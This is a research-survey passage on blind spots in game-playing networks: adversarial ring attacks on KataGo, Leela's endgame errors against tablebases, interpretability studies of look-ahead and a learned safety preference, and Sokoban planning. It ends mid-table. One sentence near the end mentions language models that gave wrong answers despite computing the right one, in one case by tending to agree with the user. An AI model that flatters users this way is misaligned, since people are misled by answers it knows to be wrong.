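A more intensive defence had nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns to train against each other. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. With search, it usually learned to win more than 95% of those games. The final attacker, which used rings, still beat the final KataGo network 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. Another attacker that used rings, which had not taken part in the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

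A network that had learned to count liberties correctly around any ring should have handled most of these variations, which barely matter to a human player. KataGo seems to have learned to handle only particular kinds of ring. The failure therefore can't be due to a total absence of rings from training, although each kind might still be too rare. Wu takes this view in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same experiments. Rings differ in size, in the number of eyes and liberties, and in the state of the groups inside and outside them, so there are an enormous number of combinations. He thinks what KataGo learns from ordinary capturing races doesn't carry over to them well enough.

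People can easily mistake a blind spot for a horizon effect. In the same discussion, one commenter thought the newer attacks looked like a "horizon blindspot problem", in which the attacker delays the collapse until the network can no longer detect it. Wu disagreed, especially about the *gift attack*, which doesn't use a ring. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, prevents the recapture. A group that had seemed dead comes back to life. The whole sequence takes only two or three moves.

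Wu found that the network's output stayed the same when he changed the version of the superko rule, even though the rule decided the result. The network therefore failed to account for the rule in these positions, although its input marks the moves that superko forbids. The rule hardly ever matters in ordinary games, and similar shapes are usually harmless. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more, as expected for a blind spot with such a short refutation.

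### A network without convolutions

Every program known to have this weakness used a convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, which can pass information directly between any two parts of the board. The program learned entirely from its own games, reached about the level of the best professionals at 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals.

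The transformer lost to rings as well. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on these games, the original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 visits without further training. After training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one of those games, the transformer captured the group inside its ring, but the attacker built another group in the same space and took the ring 80 moves later. Pelrine also beat the program with a ring.

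This rules out convolution as a necessary cause. Wu's account could still be right for convolutional networks, because a transformer might learn a different faulty rule from the same lack of examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore positions that the copies also misjudge. They did not test this by training a program another way, and they do not settle whether a much deeper transformer would succeed.

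Smaller networks can fail because they have too few layers to take in the whole board at once. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that a six-block network has this limit and may be unusually weak with very large groups. But the 40-block network has more than enough layers, and the transformer, which doesn't need to pass information from point to point, misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested networks that combine convolutional and transformer layers. They report that such a network handled ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but still misjudged some of them.

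KataGo adopted transformers in 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a Go analysis service, reports that analysis is much stronger with the same amount of search and has fewer mistakes in complicated fights, but it gives no results for circular groups. Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the problems that Go programs still have trouble with.

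## Error rates against distance to the outcome

In chess endgames with few pieces, a tablebase lists every position with its correct result. An investigator can run a program on every position, count the errors and sort them by distance to the end of the game. An error rate that rises with this distance may be a sign that the search stops too soon. Nobody can make such a list for Go positions that contain a ring of stones, so KataGo's error rate on them is unknown.

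### Measuring the distance

Working backwards from checkmate, the makers of a tablebase can number each position by its distance from mate. Let D(s) be the number of plies from position s to mate, if the winner takes the quickest route and the loser holds out as long as possible. Then

D(s) = 0 if the player to move is in checkmate

D(s) = 1 + the smallest D(s′) over the winning moves, if s is won

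D(s) = 1 + the largest D(s′) over all moves, if s is lost

Positions that never receive a number are draws. Complete tables stop at seven pieces, but Lichess's *Op1* announces a partial eight-piece set of 63 TiB.

Haque and colleagues use these distances to define the *decision depth* of a position. For a won position, it is D(s). For a drawn position in which some moves lose, it is the largest D(s′) after a losing move. In one of their examples, Black has three losing moves, which lead to mate in 15, 15 and 17 plies, so the decision depth is 17.

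Decision depth can overstate how far ahead a player has to look, because a win is often recognisable long before mate. The pawn ending described earlier, in which d4 wins and Kb3 draws, has a decision depth of 33. After d4 both sides promote a pawn. On the 15th ply White's new queen gives check along the first rank. The king has to step aside, and White takes the black queen behind it. Haque and colleagues report that Leela's value network scores the position after this check above 0.99, so a search that follows this line for 15 plies has strong evidence of the win.

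### Leela with three and four pieces

Haque and colleagues tested Leela on three three-piece endgames and six four-piece endgames. They treated symmetrical positions as one and kept only those in which some moves are errors and others are not. Leela chose one move in each position, first with the policy alone and then with searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits.

They used two networks from the same training run. The strong one had a rating of 3062, measured in games between Leela's own networks. The weak one had a rating of 1717 and came from an early stage, after 60 updates from random play. The strong network made these errors with four pieces:

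| Endgame (each side also has a king) | Positions | Policy alone | Error rate | 400 visits | Error rate | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 0.150% | 36 | 0.0018% | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 0.254% | 46 | 0.0029% | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0.010% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 0.441% | 423 | 0.0089% | 52 |
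| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 0.142% | 13 | 0.0003% | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 0.240% | 196 | 0.0036% | 26 |
| All six | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 0.231% | 714 | 0.0035% | 89 |

In queen against rook, the policy made one error in 394 positions. With 400 visits, Leela made one in about 34,000, a rate 87 times lower. In the three-piece endgames, the strong policy made five errors in 54,031 positions, and 400 visits removed all five.

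The weak policy erred in 10% of the four-piece positions. With 1,600 visits its error rate fell to 0.39%, still higher than the strong policy's 0.23% without search. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the weak network was also smaller, with 24 blocks instead of 30. Search could make up for the difference in some endgames, such as queen against rook, where the weak network with 400 visits made 3,750 errors, slightly fewer than the strong policy alone.

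### Depth or rarity

Haque and colleagues sorted the queen-against-rook errors by decision depth. With 400 visits, the search corrected all the policy's errors at shallow depths, and errors remained only at the greater depths.

Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, put the boundary at 35 plies, below which a small search left no errors. This doesn't hold in every endgame, since some search errors remained at shallow depths in queen against queen and pawn against queen. Beyond 35 plies, the error rate did not rise steadily with depth, although a trend would be hard to see with only 46 errors.

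The pattern probably arises because 400 visits cover very little of the tree. If each player has 20 legal moves, there are 420 positions within the first two plies, which is more than the budget. The search can go deeper only by following the moves that the networks favour. It can confirm a short win this way, but for a long one it depends on the value network's estimates.

The policy alone made errors even at very small depths. In all six four-piece endgames, its error rate was highest at the depths with the fewest positions. The search errors had no such relationship with the number of positions.

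Errors caused by the rarity of a position can easily look like errors caused by limited look-ahead. Suppose a policy doesn't look ahead at all, and its error rate doubles whenever a type of position becomes half as common. If the number of positions halves with every ten plies of depth, its error rate doubles every ten plies. A search running out of depth might produce the same curve. Puzzle collections can also contain fewer examples at greater depths. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of a newer Leela network, uses 20,000 puzzles for each length from mate in one to mate in four, but only 5,000 for mate in five because fewer were available.

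Rare positions with a small decision depth can distinguish between the two explanations. Leela's policy did badly on them, and a limit on look-ahead would not explain that.

But the number of positions at a depth is only a proxy for how often Leela trained on them. A tablebase lists every legal arrangement of the pieces once, whereas Leela learned from games against itself, in which some arrangements recur often and many hardly ever arise. Anderson and colleagues found that some positions with six or fewer pieces had occurred thousands of times in a database of about 200 million online games between people. A network may also apply what it learns in one endgame to another. Haque and colleagues leave it to later work to count how often each decision depth appears in Leela's training games.

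Error rates are also erratic at depths with few positions. With only 20 positions, each error changes the rate by 5 percentage points, so a few very high rates are likely even if rarity has no effect.

Positions at different depths may also differ in how many of the available moves are errors. Anderson and colleagues tried to predict which human moves were errors, using a set in which half of them were. Predictions based on the share of legal moves that were errors were 73% accurate, compared with 55% for the players' ratings and 53% for the time left on the clock. Adding information about the opponent's possible replies raised accuracy only to 75%.

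Haque and colleagues did not adjust for the share of available moves that are errors, which could matter in the drawn positions of queen against rook. These make up only about 3% of that endgame, and the policy erred in 2% of them, compared with 0.15% of the won positions. The higher error rate may reflect a lack of such draws in the policy's training, a lack of moves that avoid defeat for the side with the rook, or both. Comparing positions with the same share of errors among the available moves would help separate these explanations.

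### Four positions in detail

Haque and colleagues also followed the search visit by visit in four positions. In the table, "right" means that the value network scores the position after a winning move above the position after the drawing move.

| Moves | Decision depth | Policy | Value network | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qg1 wins, Qa1 draws | 5 | Right move second | Right | Right within a few visits |
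| Kb5 wins, Kd6 draws | 23 | Right | Wrong | Wrong at 400 visits, right at 800 |
| d4 wins, Kb3 draws | 33 | Right | Wrong | Wrong at 1,600 visits, right from about 2,700 |
| Kd3 and Kd5 win, Kc3 draws | 59 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong until about 12,000 visits |

In the position where Kb5 is correct and Kd6 only draws, each side has a queen, and the networks hardly distinguished the two moves. The policy network gave Kb5 a probability of 0.0728 and Kd6 0.0702, while the value network scored them at 0.2707 and 0.2834. For about the first 400 visits, the positions further along the Kd6 line also scored better, so the search switched from the policy's correct choice to Kd6. As it went deeper, the scores after Kb5 improved and it switched back to Kb5.

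In the pawn ending with d4, the search took about 2,200 visits to reach the positions in which White wins the queen, and the average score for d4 then jumped. Leela took about 500 more visits to switch to d4, because Kb3 was far ahead in visits.

In the last position White has a pawn against a rook, and both networks rated the drawing move, Kc3, above Kd3. The policy network gave Kc3 a probability of 0.3229 and Kd3 0.2838. The value network scored them at 0.9144 and 0.8501, so it rated the drawing move as an almost certain win. Kc3 kept the higher average score for 6,000 visits, and Kd3 overtook it in visit count about 6,000 visits later.

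A long search relies mainly on the value network, so a correct policy does little to prevent an error if the value network misevaluates the positions that follow. In at least 19 of the 89 four-piece errors that remained at 1,600 visits, the policy without search had chosen a correct move. Seventeen of these errors were in pawn-against-pawn endings.

More search eventually corrected every error in the four positions examined in detail, unlike some of KataGo's errors in Go endgames. Errors at greater decision depth also took more visits to correct. But Haque and colleagues chose these positions to illustrate different kinds of mistake, and their results with five pieces don't follow the same order.

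### A fifth piece

The thesis version of the study adds the endgame of queen and rook against queen. Haque and colleagues chose it partly because its longest win takes 131 plies. They sampled 1% of the positions at random, and an error was possible in 830,716 of those sampled.

| | Policy alone | 400 visits | 800 visits | 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won positions | 1.137% | 0.040% | 0.025% | 0.011% |
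| Drawn positions | 5.186% | 0.297% | 0.170% | 0.105% |
| All positions | 1.857% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |

The policy's error rate was about 12 times its rate in queen against queen, the same endgame without the rook. Search with 400 visits made 4.6% as many errors as the policy alone, compared with 1.5% in the four-piece endgames. The policy again made more errors at depths with fewer positions. The search's error rate tended to rise with depth and was not linked to the number of positions at each depth.

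Individual positions could depart far from this trend. In the 131-ply win, White is in check and has four legal moves. Kb3 and Kb1 win, Ka3 draws and Ka1 loses. The policy and value networks both ranked Kb3 first, and it stayed the search's top choice throughout. No search of this size could follow every defence for 131 plies. Either Leela detected something favourable in positions much nearer the start, or the correct choice was luck, since a random move would be right half the time.

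Another position has a decision depth of only 43, but Leela needed far more search to solve it. Re5 and Kd4 win, while three other king moves draw. The policy and the value network both ranked Re5 first, and the search also chose it for the first 36 visits. The search then switched to Kd6 and later to Kc6, which both draw, and settled on Kd4 only after 80,187 visits. The value network evaluated the position immediately after Re5 correctly, so the error must have come from its scores further down the tree. An investigator who tested only budgets of 400 to 1,600 visits would see a wrong move at every budget and would not discover that both a shorter and a much longer search avoid the error.

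### Stockfish and Leela without search

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) made a similar comparison between the two engines' networks. Leela's network is large and deep, while Stockfish's is a small four-layer network that scores positions quickly inside a conventional search. Stockfish's network has no policy output, so choosing a move with it requires at least a one-ply search. The test covered 17 endgames with three to five pieces, using a 1% sample of positions from each five-piece endgame.

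Leela made fewer errors overall, in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. But Stockfish was at least as good in three-piece endgames, Leela was better in most four-piece endgames, and Stockfish was better in most five-piece endgames. When Sadmine and colleagues retested four sets of positions with 400 visits, both programs improved greatly and Leela stayed ahead.

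Sadmine and colleagues set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest that Stockfish's strength limit allowed, so these figures don't measure them at full strength. The limit makes Stockfish sometimes choose weaker moves, which may have caused some of its errors. Their version of Leela also failed to keep the win in 173 of 18,081 positions with a queen against a bare king, an endgame in which Haque and colleagues' strong network made no errors.

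Sadmine and colleagues sorted the errors by a visible feature of the position rather than by depth. In endgames where Black has only a king and a pawn, they recorded whether White was attacking the pawn. With a queen and rook against a pawn, 87% of Stockfish's errors in won positions came when the pawn was under attack. Their counts give Stockfish an error rate of about 0.39% when the pawn was attacked and 0.08% when it was not. For Leela, the rates were about 1.0% and 1.3%.

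The capture is only one ply away, so a shallow search probably didn't cause Stockfish's extra errors. Sadmine and colleagues found the result surprising, because people rarely miss the chance to take a last pawn. They do not report which moves Stockfish played. It may have failed to take the pawn, or taken it when that left Black with no legal move, which is a draw by stalemate.

### Exact tests from 2026

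Connect Four and Chomp also have exact solvers. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games and checked each of the programs' moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it together with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses.

On boards of 9×10 and 10×11, the programs found a winning move in 60.9% and 47.4% of the positions that had one. They were consistently correct only near the end of the game, when little of the board remained. This looks like an effect of distance, but small boards also have fewer possible positions, so the programs may have trained on each one more often.

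The first move gives clearer evidence, because rarity can't explain errors there. Every game starts from the full board, so the programs must have trained on it constantly, yet they got the first move wrong in all 60 test games on each board. In Connect Four, the programs matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and the first mismatch usually came within the first two plies. Some of these mismatches may not be errors in the sense used here, because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher.

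Distance could cause such errors even in a policy that doesn't look ahead. Self-play labels each position with the final result of the game, and mistakes later in the game can make that label wrong. The further a position is from the end, the more chances there are for such mistakes. Kong and colleagues found that players in lost positions went on to win 14% of the time in Connect Four but only 3% to 4% of the time in Chomp. Wrong labels are therefore a more plausible explanation for the errors in Connect Four than for those in Chomp.

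Distance alone doesn't explain the Chomp results either. On 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program followed the solver on every winning turn of its sample games. The first player can win on square boards simply by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirroring the opponent's moves. Adding one column barely changes the board's size but removes the symmetry that makes mirroring work.

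Kong and colleagues then added the solver's recommended moves to the training. On the 10×11 board, the new program played all 60 games perfectly but was right in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions. It may have learned to play well only in positions its own games reach. On the 9×10 board, by contrast, there were errors in 26 of 60 games and none in 34 random positions. Kong and colleagues did not vary the search budget, so their results don't separate the policy's errors from those of the search.

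*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tests whether networks can finish a won game, which a count of errors doesn't show. The networks' weights come from direct calculation instead of training. One network, built from general rules, could force mate against every defence in only 8.66% of positions with a rook against a bare king, and in 29.16% with a queen. Against a single optimal defender, it mated in 61.79% of the rook positions. Another version read the distance to mate from a stored table and forced mate from every position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen. It played perfectly at every distance without looking ahead, because the table came from an exhaustive calculation.

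## A chess network that looks ahead and still plays the wrong move

Counting a network's errors does not show how it chose its moves. Researchers who examined the inner workings of one of Leela's policy networks found that it computes its current move partly from moves that would come later, yet it still misses some mates in two.

### Future moves inside the network

The network Jenner and colleagues examined is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It holds 768 activations (internal numbers) for each of the 64 squares, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which carry information between squares. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that sets how much information one receives from the other. At the end, the network scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed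 that the network would also store information about later moves on the squares those moves involve.

The researchers wanted positions that a player without look-ahead would probably get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a recorded best line, and ran a far smaller Leela network on them. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela itself gave each at least 50%. The small network also had to give the opponent's first reply at least 50%, which made the line nearly forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White plays a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4.

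Their main method was *activation patching*, copying activations from one position into the network's calculation for another, as in the ladder experiments on Leela Zero. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made an altered position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. The change had to cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly affecting the small network, so it probably mattered for a reason that simple rules overlook. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the altered position.

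They measured the effect on the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square where the third ply lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from this square, the altered square and the landing square of the first ply, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. In the last few layers, the landing square of the first ply mattered most, apparently because information about the third ply had moved there.

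A single attention head in layer 12 carries some of the look-ahead information. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *ablation*, removing a component to see what depends on it. They zeroed the one weight that lets information pass from the third ply's square to the first ply's square. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the winning move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

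Other heads seem to compute the effects of a later move. Some link squares a knight's move apart, and others follow the moves of bishops or rooks. If the third ply puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information about its effects from that square to the rest of the board. Jenner and colleagues blocked this flow only in the heads that matched the piece, in puzzles with lines longer than three plies. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

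They also trained a *probe*, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. The probe was given the landing square of the first ply and had to predict the landing square of the third. Using activations from after layer 12, it was 92% accurate on puzzles it had not trained on. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so most of the accuracy came from what Leela's layers had learned to compute. A probe can detect information that a network never uses, but the patching and ablation results show that Leela's output depends on this information.

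These results show that the network looks ahead in some positions, but not how often, because the filters selected unusual positions. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first ply, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The figure for the unfiltered puzzles was 47%. Where the two squares differed, the effects were generally weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

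### Longer lines and alternative moves

Jenner and colleagues followed one line per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied their methods to longer lines and to positions with two promising moves.

The evidence of look-ahead was weaker for moves further ahead. In puzzles with seven-ply lines, a probe identified the landing square of the seventh ply only slightly better than a probe on a random network did. Patching that square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that seven plies is close to the network's limit.

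The kind of line mattered as well as the distance. The fifth ply had a strong effect when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's previous move and the player then moved somewhere else, but almost none when the player moved to the square the opponent had just occupied. The third ply showed the same contrast. The layer-12 head that Jenner and colleagues had found was more important in lines ending in mate, while another head in the same layer was more active in other lines. A conventional five-ply search examines every line to at least that depth, but Leela's internal look-ahead reaches further in some kinds of line than in others, so its errors need not begin at any particular depth.

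To look for signs that Leela compares lines, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which it gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and strongly predicted how both lines would continue. Only 609 qualified. Patching the third-ply square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

A search would produce this result, but so could a simpler mechanism in which two separate patterns each add to the score of their own first move. Because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, lowering one candidate's score raises the other's probability. The experiment therefore shows that Leela represents two lines at once, but not that it compares them. It also doesn't show that Leela generates candidate lines and scores them against an objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. Cruz accepts that the tests cannot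 distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### Puzzles solved in the middle layers

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek's *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026) found many errors in the same network on lines of three plies, even though its look-ahead may not fade until around seven. The paper identified these errors by comparing the network's final choice with the move it ranked highest after each earlier layer.

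Their method, the *logit lens*, feeds activations from partway through the network to the policy output and reads off a probability for every move. This is possible because each layer of a transformer adds to the activations it receives, so the intermediate activations have roughly the same format as the final ones. Leela also rescales its activations after each addition, which makes a direct reading unreliable. Sandmann and colleagues solved this by setting the additions of all later layers to zero and keeping the rescaling. The lens needs no training, so it has not learned to imitate the final answer.

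The early policies play real chess, though badly. In a tournament between policies read from different points in the network, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10 and 1670 after layer 13. The complete network reached 2268. The middle layers' ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking. The last few layers reorder the candidate moves instead of just raising the probability of the one already ranked first.

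The complete network solved 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary Lichess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues' figures imply that in about 450 of the roughly 1,140 failures, an earlier layer had found the solution but the final output was wrong. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

For closer study, they used Jenner and colleagues' filters again to collect 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In each forgotten puzzle, the network also had to give every later move by the winning side a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played, so its difficulty was in starting the winning line. The puzzles may contain a second winning move, but the network gave such moves only 0.7% of its probability on average, so nearly all its choices were real errors.

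Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice. The winning move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, yet the network chose a quiet move in 68.3%. In 45.6%, the line ends in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. Filtering out puzzles that a weak network can solve raises the share of sacrifices, but even among the ordinary puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

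In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, giving check. All other moves lose.

| Policy read after | Queen takes f1 | Queen retreats to c8 | Queen retreats to d7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 (the output) | 5.8% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

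The winning move ranked first after every layer except the last. Its lead after layer 0 can hardly come from look-ahead, because the three moves ranked just below it were also queen captures, and all of them lose. The early layers favour captures. After layer 12, the winning capture had risen to 88.3% and the three losing ones had fallen to about 6% combined, so by then something in the network distinguished it from them.

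### Whether look-ahead still worked

A middle layer can therefore pick the right move for a poor reason. To find out whether look-ahead had contributed, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles.

The results resembled those for solved puzzles. Patching the third ply's landing square again had an unusually large effect on the winning move. In 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for this test, the effect was larger than 95% of the effects from patching a random square. It was smaller than in the solved puzzles, partly because the winning move already had a low probability. Probes identified the third ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In the queen example, it cut the final probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

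The network represented the winning continuation, and this information still raised the probability of the right move. It is harder to establish that look-ahead had put the move first earlier. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move led after layer 13. When they zeroed the weight in layer 12, the move lost the lead in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they zeroed the head's strongest other weight as a control. When they also zeroed the corresponding weight of a head in layer 13, the move lost the lead in 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the same kind of control.

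These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles, the experiment does not show that the network needed look-ahead to rank the winning move first, since a preference for checks and captures might have been enough.

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network scored the position after the winning move above the position after the network's own choice. Trying both moves and comparing the scores would therefore have corrected nearly all the errors. Before either move was made, however, the value network put the probability of a win at only 21.6% on average, compared with 75.6% after the winning move. In the queen example, the probability rose from 1.4% to 99.8%.

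If the network had worked out the win, its value for the puzzle position might be expected to be high already. Sandmann and colleagues explain that the value network learned from Leela's own games, so its prediction should reflect the moves Leela is likely to make. Write W(s) for the probability of winning from position s, π(m) for the policy's probability for move m, and s_m for the position after that move. Then, roughly,

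W(s) = Σ π(m) · W(s_m)

where the sum covers all legal moves and every W is from the point of view of the same player. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side averaged 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that the value network predicted directly. The policy gave the winning move only 16.9% on average, so the value was low as well. The two outputs agree with each other in these positions, and an investigator who compared them before the move would find nothing amiss.

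### A learned preference for safe moves

The network loses most of the forgotten solutions in its last layer. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, followed by a *feed-forward* step, which processes each square separately. After the last layer's attention step, the network still solved 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles. It lost those solutions in the final feed-forward step.

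Sandmann and colleagues propose that this step applies a learned preference for safe moves. Such a preference would help in most games but lead to the wrong move in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

To measure the preference, they used parts of the handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 8, a version from 2016. These parts give separate scores for features such as king safety and threats. For a feature with score c, they calculated how much the policy after layer ℓ would change that score on average:

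Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s_m) − c(s)]

In 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the network's early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

A shift of this kind could accompany the errors without causing them, so Sandmann and colleagues changed it directly. They calculated which change in the activations would make the network put more weight on reducing the opponent's threats. After layer 13, they pushed the activations of all squares in the opposite direction, by half their usual size. This technique, called *steering*, recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the push. Pushes in random directions had much less effect on the ordinary puzzles.

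The 71.7% probably overstates how many solutions the safety preference had suppressed. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so any push towards aggressive moves should solve some of them, whether or not the network had found the answer. Among the ordinary puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones but also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. With steering, the network solved 519 ordinary puzzles that it had previously got wrong and failed 129 that it had previously got right.

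Sandmann and colleagues checked whether steering worked only by favouring certain types of move. They measured how well each Stockfish feature distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Features that distinguished them better also tended to be somewhat better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for the forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety features worked considerably better than this correlation predicts, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked slightly better. Safety therefore seems to explain part of the steering effect that move types alone do not.

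The Stockfish features are only stand-ins for whatever the network has learned. Each one scores a single position after one move, and Leela may use concepts that match none of them. Sandmann and colleagues also don't know how the last layer carries out the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks of different sizes, but ran the causal tests on just one.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* examines a separate case in a newer Leela network. White can mate at once by taking on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move 28.8% and a pawn capture on g7 35.8%. The study traces the mate's lower figure to features that put too much weight on defence around White's pawn on g2, which agrees with the safety explanation. However, it covers a single position, and the capture on g7 gives check, so "safe" cannot simply mean quiet.

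### What the training search would have chosen

These errors could also have come from the searches that Leela's policy was trained to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the training search on every forgotten puzzle with its original settings. The searches stopped after a median of 861 visits. The winning move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network's target would almost always have favored the solution. The last layer, which follows layer 13, moved the policy away from that target in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones.

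Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the training objective was sound and that the network had generalized a sensible preference to positions it had most likely never been trained on. Their argument has one gap. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network learned from searches guided by an earlier Leela network, and that earlier network may have missed some solutions that the search finds today.

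Search also corrects the errors during play. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full program on the forgotten puzzles at several search budgets, first with the normal policy and then with the policy read after layer 13.

| Visits | Solved with the normal policy | Solved with the policy after layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
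| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

Eight visits are enough for more than half of the puzzles because the value network usually scores the position after the sacrifice correctly once the search has tried that move. The normal policy gives the winning move a low prior, so the search takes longer to try it. On the puzzles the network already solved, the normal policy was better, but its advantage had nearly disappeared by 32 visits.

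A network that works without an outside search has no such correction. Sandmann and colleagues point to language models that gave wrong answers even though other researchers could read the correct answer from the middle layers. In one case the prompt contained false examples, and in another the model tended to agree with the user. Sandmann and colleagues think the same conflict between a computed answer and a learned preference could arise in any network trained on a broad range of data, but they tested only chess.

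### How the errors look from outside

An investigator who could see only the greedy policy's moves would reasonably conclude that the network follows a rule such as "don't sacrifice" and never looks ahead. The network misses mates in two, where the decisive consequence is three plies away. It fails mostly when the right move gives up material, and it plays a quiet move instead. A few visits of outside search correct most of the errors. These are typical signs of a heuristic blind spot.

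The investigator would be right, or nearly right, about the rule but wrong about the look-ahead. In most of the forgotten puzzles, the network had represented the winning continuation and used it to raise the probability of the right move, but its preference for safety outweighed that effect. The missed mates that Zhou and Riis found in an older Leela network could have the same explanation, or that network might never have represented the mates, and its moves would look the same in either case.

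## Networks on puzzles with a known look-ahead distance

In chess, positions that demand longer look-ahead are often unusual in other ways. Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by generating their own puzzles, for which they can measure or set how far ahead a player has to look. In some experiments they also control how often a network trains on puzzles of each distance.

### Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so some pushes, such as one into a corner, are irreversible. Even a push that puts a box on a target may block the only route to another target. A player who pushes boxes onto targets whenever possible can therefore make the puzzle unsolvable long before this becomes apparent.

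Guez and colleagues trained a network on levels with four boxes. It learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search and no model of the rules. The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and it keeps its activations from one move to the next. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of ordinary test levels. Guez and colleagues then got harder levels by removing those that a trained network could already solve.

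Because the network keeps its activations, an experimenter can give it more computing time by cancelling its first few moves, so that it continues to run while the board stays the same. Up to ten of these extra steps raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and compared its results on each level with and without six extra steps.

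| Effect of six extra steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|
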